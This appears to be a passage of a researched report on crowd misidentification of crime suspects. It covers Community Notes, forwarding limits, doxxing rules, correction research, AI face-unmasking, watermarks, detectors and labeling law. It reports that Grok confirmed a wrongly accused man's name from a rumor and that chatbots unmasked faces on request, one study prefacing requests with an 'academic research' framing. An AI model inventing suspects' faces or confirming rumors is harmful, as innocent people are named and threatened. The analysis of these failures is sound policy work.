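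X's program probably writes faster than Li and Bakker's because it can draw on wider lists. But the number of notes is growing much faster than the number of ratings people give them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%. Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose only about 3%. Miller and colleagues try to save ratings by having their program delete notes that are doing badly, and its notes used 22% of ratings.

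X has also tried letting people improve notes drafted by Grok. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that revisions improved these notes, but raters judged only 1.8% of them helpful, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9% of notes by people alone. The collaborative notes also took longer to get a verdict. The median revised note had five raters, while the median human note had 23. Most people who rated a first version did not rate the second.

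It is unclear how well any of these systems would handle a manhunt. The program's two writers, both versions of Grok, search the web and X, so they could pick up the same rumor that led Grok to confirm Michael Mallinson's name. The program can decline to write when sources are inadequate, and other models check its drafts, safeguards that a chatbot reply may lack. These would also tend to keep it from publishing in the first hours, when few sources exist. Miller and colleagues observe that human writers often do better on fast-moving topics.

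### Meta's change from fact-checkers to notes

In the United States, Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking partners with notes from contributors on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, says the company is also testing notes in 16 Latin American countries but still uses fact-checkers outside the United States. As on X, contributors who usually disagree must find a note helpful before anyone else sees it.

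Under the old system, Meta reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers had rated false. A note doesn't affect how widely Meta distributes a post or who can share it. The change removes one way to limit how many people see an accusation, and notes on X barely reduce views. Notes also can't be added to private posts or messages, where people can spread a name or send threats. Meta does notify some of the people who commented on or shared a post if it later gets a note, so a correction could reach people who saw an accusation early, even if they never return to the post.

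*Community Notes*, an advisory opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, concludes that delays and the small number of published notes raise serious doubts about whether the system can deal with misinformation linked to harm. The board advises Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or long conflict, partly because armed groups could manipulate the ratings. The opinion concerns expansion abroad and does not evaluate how notes were working in the United States. Professional fact-checkers were often slow too, but they could publish without the agreement of people who disliked their conclusions.

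### Slowing the sharing

WhatsApp can't attach notes to false claims because it can't read its users' messages, so it limited forwarding. Users could once forward a message to as many as 256 chats at a time. In July 2018, after the killings in India, WhatsApp began limiting Indian users to five chats, and in January 2019 it applied that limit worldwide. With groups of up to 256 people, one person could then forward a message to at most about 1,280 people at once, compared with about 65,500 under the 256-chat limit. In April 2020, WhatsApp limited messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards to one chat at a time. It reported a 70% drop in such messages.

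That figure doesn't show what happened to dangerous rumors in particular, and people can copy a message instead of forwarding it. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the limits using data from public groups. Compared with a limit of 256, a limit of five could slow a message's spread by up to a hundredfold, but a very contagious message could still reach the whole network quickly. A delay helps when police expect to name a suspect soon. It would have helped less in the Indian cases, where there was no real culprit and a mob could form from one village group. Police were also making arrests and warning the public at the time, so nobody can credit the limit alone with any fall in violence.

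Prompts slow people down by asking them to think before they share. In 2021, TikTok reported that when it labeled some videos as unverified and asked users whether they were sure they wanted to share them, users shared those videos 24% less often. A reduction of this size can be enough to stop a video from spreading. If every ten viewers bring in twelve more, the audience keeps growing. With 24% fewer shares, they bring in about nine, and the video eventually stops spreading.

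*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of a gentler prompt on more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable websites. The researchers privately asked them to judge the accuracy of a single headline. Over the next day, the links these users shared came from somewhat better sources. The method relies on people recognizing a doubtful claim once they stop to think, but someone who has just seen a match between an enhanced face and a portrait may look again and feel more certain.

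### Rules against naming and doxxing

If a platform removed every post naming a suspect whom the police have not named, it would remove correct names too. The Minnesota Star Tribune identified the agent who shot Renee Good while the government refused to, and this rule would have removed posts linking to that article. The platform could make an exception for names reported by established news organizations, but some of them repeated the accusation against Tripathi.

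In November 2019, Facebook and YouTube removed posts naming the supposed whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment, but Twitter allowed the name, so people could still find it there. A ban on naming suspects would have the same weakness, and it could also feed suspicion, as the missing web pages at Brown did.

Meta's rules are narrower. It removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, so a moderator has to decide that an accusation is false and dangerous, perhaps before anyone knows who committed the crime. Enforcement can also hurt the wrong person. Steven Grove, the gun-shop owner, lost his Facebook account after the false accusation in Minneapolis.

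Reddit already had a rule against posting personal information when its users accused Tripathi. In its April 2013 apology, the company said it had adopted the rule because searches for a person's identity often turned into witch hunts against innocent people. It had hoped the search for the bombers would be different. After Boston, Reddit therefore changed its enforcement more than its principles. Its site-wide rules still forbid revealing personal information to provoke harassment, and volunteer moderators can set stricter rules for their own forums. The Providence forum's restraint in 2025 is encouraging, but it is only one example.

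Doxxing rules mostly apply after someone has been named. X forbids posting private details such as home addresses and personal phone numbers without permission, but its policy has long excluded names, workplaces, accusations and rumors from its definition of private information. A user can therefore falsely call a man a murderer and name his shop without breaking X's doxxing rules. Since 2022, Meta has moved toward stricter protection of home addresses, ending an exception for those that were already public.

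There is some evidence that protecting victims helps. In *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* (2017), Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues searched 1.7 million text files from sites where people post private details, and followed the social media accounts named in them. Victims were more likely than other users to close their accounts, but they did so less often after Facebook and Instagram introduced new protections against abuse. The study tracked only accounts, so it provides little evidence about threats by phone or at someone's door.

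### When officials clear or name someone

Police, unlike volunteers, can give the public the right name. According to Starbird and colleagues, this ended the rumor about Tripathi within a few hours, although corrections had already begun to catch up with it.

A denial is weaker when it doesn't name the person, as Rhode Island's attorney general found when he tried to counter the rumor about Kharbouch. But if officials clear one person, their later silence about someone else may look like confirmation.

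Police can sometimes release a description instead of a name. In Southport, a police statement that the suspect had been born in Cardiff did not stop the rumor that he was an asylum seeker. In May 2025, after a man drove a car into a crowd in Liverpool, the same police force announced about two hours later that it had arrested a 53-year-old white British man from the area. No riots followed. The two crimes were too different to attribute this to the announcement alone, but it made an invented suspect much less plausible.

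In August 2025, British police leaders issued guidance encouraging forces to consider releasing the ethnicity and nationality of people charged in high-profile cases. The public gets these details sooner, but may also come to expect them. If police leave out a suspect's ethnicity in a later case, some people will treat the omission as a clue.

Even a correct name can cause a new misidentification. People harassed a serviceman who shared a name with the Twin Falls gunman, for example. Police could reduce this risk by releasing the suspect's age, hometown and photograph with the name.

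### What remains after a correction

Corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, but the original claim can still influence them. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said there were oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did this less when another report offered a different cause, such as arson.

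This result helps explain why naming the real culprit works better than a denial. A person who learns only that Tripathi is not the bomber still has no explanation for the attack and still recognizes his face. After the FBI named the Tsarnaevs, people had an explanation for the attack that did not involve him.

Researchers disagree about how long the effects of corrections last. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, ran experiments in four countries and found that most improvements in the accuracy of people's beliefs were still detectable more than two weeks later. Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, found that the improvements faded within weeks. The difference may depend on whether people keep hearing the false claim. An accusation tied to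 one attack should come up less often than claims about a pandemic, unless a political movement adopts it.

A false accusation may damage a person's reputation even among people who believe the correction. In Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016), participants read that a fictional political candidate had accepted a donation from a convicted felon, then immediately read a correction. They accepted the correction but still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the accusation did. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo* (1981), Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues found that even headlines asking whether someone had done wrong damaged readers' impressions of that person, as did headlines denying the wrongdoing, though to a lesser degree. A note that begins with the accused person's name and the word "shooter" could have a similar effect on people who had not heard the rumor. Starting with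 the real suspect's name, or with the fact that police have not named anyone, would avoid most of that risk.

These experiments used invented or unfamiliar people and measured opinions soon afterward, so they can't show whether an employer would turn someone down years later. Evidence from real accusations covers longer periods. In *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences*, Brooks and Greenberg (2021) reviewed studies of wrongly accused people and found lasting damage to mental health, relationships, work and reputation. But many of the people in those studies had gone through arrest, trial or prison, which may do more harm than a few days of online abuse.

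The case of Richard Jewell, the security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, was closer to a modern online accusation. News organizations reported within days that the FBI suspected him, and reporters surrounded his home. Federal prosecutors cleared him by letter after 88 days, but the real bomber did not plead guilty until 2005. Until then, people who doubted the letter had no confessed culprit to blame instead.

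## What limits, labels and detectors achieve

A correction usually arrives after people have seen the accusation. AI companies can act earlier by making their tools refuse to draw a suspect's face. If a tool does draw it, a mark in the picture can warn people who see it later, and detection software can look for signs of AI in unmarked pictures. But refusals, marks and detection software all deal with how someone made a picture, so they do nothing when a crowd accuses a stranger using text or a genuine photograph, as crowds did in Boston, Southport and Bend.

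### What the companies allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them and identifying people remotely in real time in public places. They also prohibit using a person's photorealistic likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Harassment, defamation and distributing people's private information are banned too, and police need OpenAI's approval before using its tools for law enforcement.

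None of these rules mentions sharpening or unmasking a face. Someone who asks ChatGPT to remove a gunman's mask is not building a database, and editing a still photograph is not real-time identification. The rule on likenesses comes closest, because a generated face on a real body can easily pass for a photograph. But the face may not be a likeness of anyone, and the user breaks the rule only by using the image misleadingly, which usually happens on another company's platform.

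An earlier rule in OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) was stricter. It barred users from editing images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, it would require someone retouching a wedding photograph to get consent from every guest in it.

Other companies' rules leave similar gaps. Google's December 2024 policy forbids using biometric data without legally required consent, tracking people without their consent and impersonating someone to deceive. xAI's January 2025 policy forbids violating people's privacy and depicting them pornographically. Neither has a rule specifically about hidden faces. Anthropic tells developers that its chatbot, Claude, refuses to name people in images. A user can still look for a name by uploading the picture to a face search engine.

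X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, after users had it undress women and children in photographs. It first let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account on X, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These limits concerned sexualized pictures. About four weeks later, users got Grok to remove the ski mask from the figure in the Nancy Guthrie footage, so the limits either did not cover unmasking or failed to stop it. Charging for the tool reduces the number of people who can use it, but anyone can copy a picture that a subscriber posts.

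### What the tools did when asked

In their unmasking study, Cooper and Farid requested more than 1,200 reconstructed faces from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and they report no refusals. The photographs showed almost 500 people, and the tools had no way to check whether any of them had consented. At the time, or only months earlier, OpenAI's published guidance barred editing pictures of real people without consent, so the written rule did not control what ChatGPT did.

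Cooper and Farid began each request by saying that it was for academic research, which may have made the tools more likely to comply. But users in Minneapolis apparently needed no such explanation. PolitiFact reports that Grok fulfilled their requests to remove the agent's mask. Cooper and Farid also used ordinary portraits and medical masks, so their study can't show whether a tool would refuse if the picture showed a gunman at a crime scene or if the user said they wanted to identify him. Researchers could easily test the effect of the explanation by sending the same masked face with different ones.

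OpenAI has since replaced the model in the study. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes several layers of checks. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded pictures, looking for malicious edits, and inspects the finished image before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested these checks with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The main new model showed the user a forbidden image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, a difference that could be due to chance. The results cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and other wrongdoing, along with a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising pictures of real people, but there is no separate result for unmasking. A low failure rate means that the checks enforce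 OpenAI's policy well, but if the policy does not prohibit unmasking, even perfect enforcement would not prevent it.

The new model also preserves more of the original picture when it edits, which could make false faces more convincing. In the Kirk case, Grok mangled the eagle on the suspect's shirt, and fact-checkers used the error to show that the picture was fake. They would have fewer such errors to find if a tool copied the shirt correctly and invented only the face.

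### The price of refusing

A strict ban on restoring faces would block many harmless requests, such as repairing a scratched portrait of a grandparent. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post in the newsletter reservoirsamples about OpenAI's launch decisions, argues that companies should count the useful things people never make because of restrictions based on worst-case fears. It also explains why OpenAI let public figures opt out of being depicted by the tool instead of deciding who was important enough to protect. An opt-out list would not have helped Steven Grove, because nobody asked Grok to draw him and nothing would have led the tool to connect the agent's picture with a gun-shop owner in Missouri.

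A filter that tries to block only pictures of suspects would also block many harmless ones, because so few requests involve suspects. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests to restore a face concern an unknown suspect. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would stop 90 suspect pictures and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless pictures for each suspect one. Ten suspect pictures would still get through, and a crowd needs only one because it can be shared widely.

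Companies could limit both problems by refusing fewer requests and changing what their tools return. A tool could brighten or enlarge a blurry still without inventing detail, which is all many users need, and refuse to draw features behind a mask. During a manhunt, a company could also block edits of the stills police have released, much as platforms match copies of known illegal images. This would not affect family photographs, but users could try to evade the block by cropping the still or photographing their screens.

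None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company checking the request. Refusals by the major companies would still matter, because many people in a crowd use whatever tool is built into the platform. X users can ask Grok to generate a new face by replying to a post, whereas installing a model takes time and some skill. But if one person installs a model and posts the image it generates, the others don't need a tool.

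### How marks work, and how pictures lose them

A provenance mark can be a signed record attached to a picture's file or a pattern hidden in the picture itself. The signed record lists which tool made or edited the picture and when. The company signs it with a cryptographic key, so software can check that the record came from the company and that nobody has changed it. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers and news organizations also use it for genuine photographs.

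The signed record is easy to lose because it is separate from the pixels. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and uploading, resizing or converting a picture can also remove it. OpenAI gave these weaknesses as its reason for adding an invisible watermark in May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). It had relied on signed records for images since 2024, so a screenshot of a ChatGPT face from the Kirk or Minneapolis searches would probably have carried no mark.

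Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark changes pixels slightly in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. A screenshot usually keeps the pattern because it copies the pixels, but heavy cropping or compression can destroy it. Pictures shared from app to app during a manhunt often go through both.

Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's public checker, but the results are easy to misread. A positive result means that an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture. As OpenAI warns, it doesn't show how much the tool changed, so the checker could give the same result for a photograph that someone had only brightened and for one with an invented face. A negative result shows even less, because the picture may have lost its marks or come from another company's tool. Some older OpenAI models, including the one in Cooper and Farid's study, also don't mark their pictures when developers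 use them directly. A crowd that uploads a face generated by Grok and finds no mark could wrongly take this as evidence that the face is real.

Marks help most readers only if platforms turn them into visible labels. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn mostly rely on users to disclose realistic AI content, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026). They usually automatically label pictures made with their own tools, and some also read C2PA records.

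Audits in 2025 found that platforms often failed to label AI-made images and videos. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 of them on several platforms, which correctly labeled only about 30%. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

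### A watermark that police overlooked

A Grok watermark did not stop the Washington County sheriff's office from posting a picture during the Kirk manhunt. The watermark was still on the picture after it was copied from X to Facebook, and anyone could see it without special software.

The person who posted the picture may not have noticed the watermark, in which case a larger one would help. If they did notice it but thought an AI-improved picture was better evidence, the wording matters more than the size. Viewers who see the name "Grok" learn which tool was used, but not that the tool made up the nose. Openly calling the Twin Falls picture "enhanced" did not stop it from spreading.

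The word "enhanced" suggests that the picture shows the same person more clearly. CBS News found that one enhanced picture made the 22-year-old suspect in the Kirk case look much older. A label such as "AI guessed this person's face" would describe the problem better, but the experiments that Höltervennhoff and colleagues review used more general words. In one of those experiments, people understood "AI generated" correctly but took "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

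### What labels do to belief

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Participants judged whether social media posts were true. True and false claims each appeared with both AI-generated and real pictures. One group saw no labels, while another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. A third saw labels on some real pictures and none on some AI pictures, as might happen on a real platform.

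| Post | What happened when people saw labels |
|---|---|
| False claim with an AI picture | More people recognized that it was false |
| True claim with an AI picture | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim with a real picture | Fewer people recognized that it was false |
| True claim with a real picture | No clear change |

Labels helped only slightly. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and no label as a sign that it was true, instead of thinking harder about the claim.

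The researchers also measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person rated true, and F is the share of false claims the person rated true. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A score of 0 means the person could not tell true from false. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse overall, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

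The loss of accuracy on false claims with real pictures matters most for accusations, because these pictures are miscaptioned images, like the Virginia mugshot in the Bend case. The researchers' statistical model implies that labels on other posts made people about three percentage points less likely to reject such claims, a loss about as large as the gain in accuracy for AI pictures. If both effects held for the misleading images that Chrysidis and colleagues collected, most of which were miscaptioned, more people would believe false posts if every AI picture were labeled.

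That calculation probably overstates the harm. Participants saw labels repeatedly in a short survey. Someone scrolling through a feed may rarely see one, and would then have less reason to infer anything from a missing label. The experiment also used general news posts, not posts about suspects.

The evidence that unlabeled fakes gain trust is less direct. People were worse at rejecting false claims with AI pictures when some of the pictures lacked labels than when all had them. This shows that missing labels remove the benefit of labeling, but not that an unlabeled fake becomes more believable than it would be if no platform used labels. Earlier research on fact-checking warnings did find that readers trusted posts without a warning more, because they assumed someone had checked them.

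Labels may do even less to stop sharing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe an experiment with ten label designs. Every design made people think the content was AI-made, but none changed how much they engaged with it. Someone who believes a generated face is a good guess at what a suspect looks like has no reason to stop sharing it because it is labeled as AI-made.

### Spotting fakes without a mark

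People are poor at recognizing AI pictures by eye. In Pavão's test, participants correctly identified 56% of the real photographs and 52% of the AI-generated ones. Practice helped little. Participants who took longer did better, but they averaged only about seven seconds per picture, and people scrolling through a feed probably spend less. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%.

These figures may be too pessimistic for a manhunt, because participants had nothing to compare the pictures with. When police publish the original still, a viewer can check whether the shirt, watch or glasses match. PolitiFact exposed the altered Kirk picture this way. Police could make the comparison easier by keeping every official image on one page and linking to it whenever they ask for tips. Comparison would still not help with a picture whose source nobody knows, such as the one from Twin Falls.

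Automatic detectors do better than people did in Pavão's test, but not by enough to settle most cases. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images that circulated on X between 2023 and 2025 and an equal number of real photographs that users miscaptioned. The first three systems in the table are specialized detectors, and the others are general AI models that the researchers asked to label each picture as AI or real.

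| System | AI images caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 41.5% | 24.7% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 52.8% | 30.5% | 61.0% |
| BFree | 52.7% | 27.8% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.3% | 21.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 15.1% | 69.9% |

GPT-5-mini, the system with the fewest false alarms, would still be unreliable on a normal mix of misleading pictures. In a thousand such posts from the same collection, about 602 would have miscaptioned photographs and 163 AI-generated images. GPT-5-mini would flag about 90 of the AI images and 91 of the real photographs, so about half of its alarms would be wrong, even without counting edited pictures.

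The detectors also got worse at catching AI images as image generators improved. RINE caught 74.7% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. Gemma fell from 82.2% to 62.2%, and Grok from 61.1% to 45.7%. The false alarm rate stayed about the same. The detectors missed more because newer AI images contained fewer of the flaws that the software looks for.

The study somewhat understates what an up-to-date detector could do, because the researchers used existing systems without retraining them on newer images, and both detectors and general models have improved since. Some test pictures may also have had the wrong label, because the researchers sorted them mostly by software. But detectors still have to learn from each new generator's images, and the pictures that spread in a manhunt may come from a tool released that month. A photo of a suspect unmasked with AI could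 be especially hard to detect because most of it may be genuine.

Volunteers who write Community Notes already use chatbots to judge pictures. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes about images mentioned Grok more often than any other AI system. Some of those notes name Grok as the tool that made the picture, but others link to Grok's answer about whether it is real. If Grok misses a fake, a volunteer who relies on it could wrongly tell readers that the picture is genuine.

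Fact-checkers combine several methods. For the Twin Falls picture, Tuquero used the detector ImageWhisperer, which flagged the distorted hands on the rifle, and then consulted computer scientists and the police. On August 3, two days after the picture appeared, a police spokesman still could not confirm whether it was authentic. The fact-check, published the next day, was careful and convincing but came too late to affect what most people had already seen.

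### Altered pictures of the right person

A label or detector can establish that AI altered a picture, but this does not settle whether the accused person is guilty. The cases include every combination:

| | The person named or shown was the culprit or official suspect | The person named or shown was innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine picture | FBI stills of the suspect in the Kirk shooting | Virginia mugshot posted as the Bend gunman |
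| AI-altered picture | Enhanced versions of the Kirk stills; the Twin Falls picture | Unmasked face posted with the name Steve Grove |

The users who took the enhanced Kirk picture as proof that the FBI had arrested the wrong man should have concluded only that Grok had changed a face. Proving that a picture is fake removes it as evidence but doesn't change the strength of the other evidence about the suspect.

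The same distinction applies to events. Full Fact pointed out a missing head in the altered image of Alex Pretti's shooting, which is a sign that AI changed the picture, but the shooting was real.

Labels would also miss much of an accusation like the one against Steven Grove. A post could show the generated face beside real photographs of him, which would correctly carry no label, or it could give only his name.

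### Who must mark AI images

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer image generators to make their tools mark pictures in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the marks. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. A July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), so both groups must now comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Companies don't have to mark pictures that were circulating before August 2.

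Whether the marking duty covers an enhanced suspect photograph depends on how much the tool changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt sharpening for clarity, noise reduction and colorizing black-and-white pictures, but require a mark when a face is replaced or substantially modified. Unmasking almost certainly requires a mark, because the tool removes an object and draws new features. AI enhancement is harder to classify, since a user who types "sharpen this" may get slightly crisper edges or a different person's face. The sensible reading is that a tool must mark any picture in which it has invented features that could affect who the person seems to be. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

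The law also lets most members of a crowd post these pictures without a label. Organizations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, but the Commission's examples of exempt private use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and sharing them on social media. An account that regularly earns money from its posts may not be exempt. Police can also be exempt when the law authorizes them to use a system to investigate crimes.

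Platforms that only host a picture have no duty under the EU's AI Act to label it, although the Commission encourages them to keep marks intact. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce certain risks. A company that offers an AI tool inside its own service, as X does with Grok, can have duties as the provider of the tool as well as the host of the post.

Even when a company complies fully, a reader may see no warning, because the guidelines only require the detection result to be available when someone chooses to check a picture. This helps a journalist or a suspicious user, but it does little for someone who sees a sharp face in a feed, believes it and shares it.

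About 190 organizations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labeling by the end of July, according to the European Commission. OpenAI says it and several other major providers are among them. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover marking and labeling duties, so a complete image generator released under an open license must still mark its output. But someone who publishes only a model, without the software that makes it a working system, has no such duty. A private user could combine that model with other software and produce unmarked faces without anyone breaking the marking rules.

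The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the EU's Digital Omnibus also banned "nudifier" apps, which remove the clothes from images of real people, from December 2026. The ban covers intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. It does not cover tools that remove a mask from an image of a person.

Most of the cases involving generated faces happened in the United States, where Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI images to be marked. China has required both AI providers and platforms to label AI content since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI images and offer a detection tool. Legislators moved its start date to August 2, 2026. An amendment also requires large platforms, beginning in January 2027, to show users the provenance information they find in a picture. That rule could warn people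 who never thought to check, provided that the mark is still there when the picture reaches the platform.
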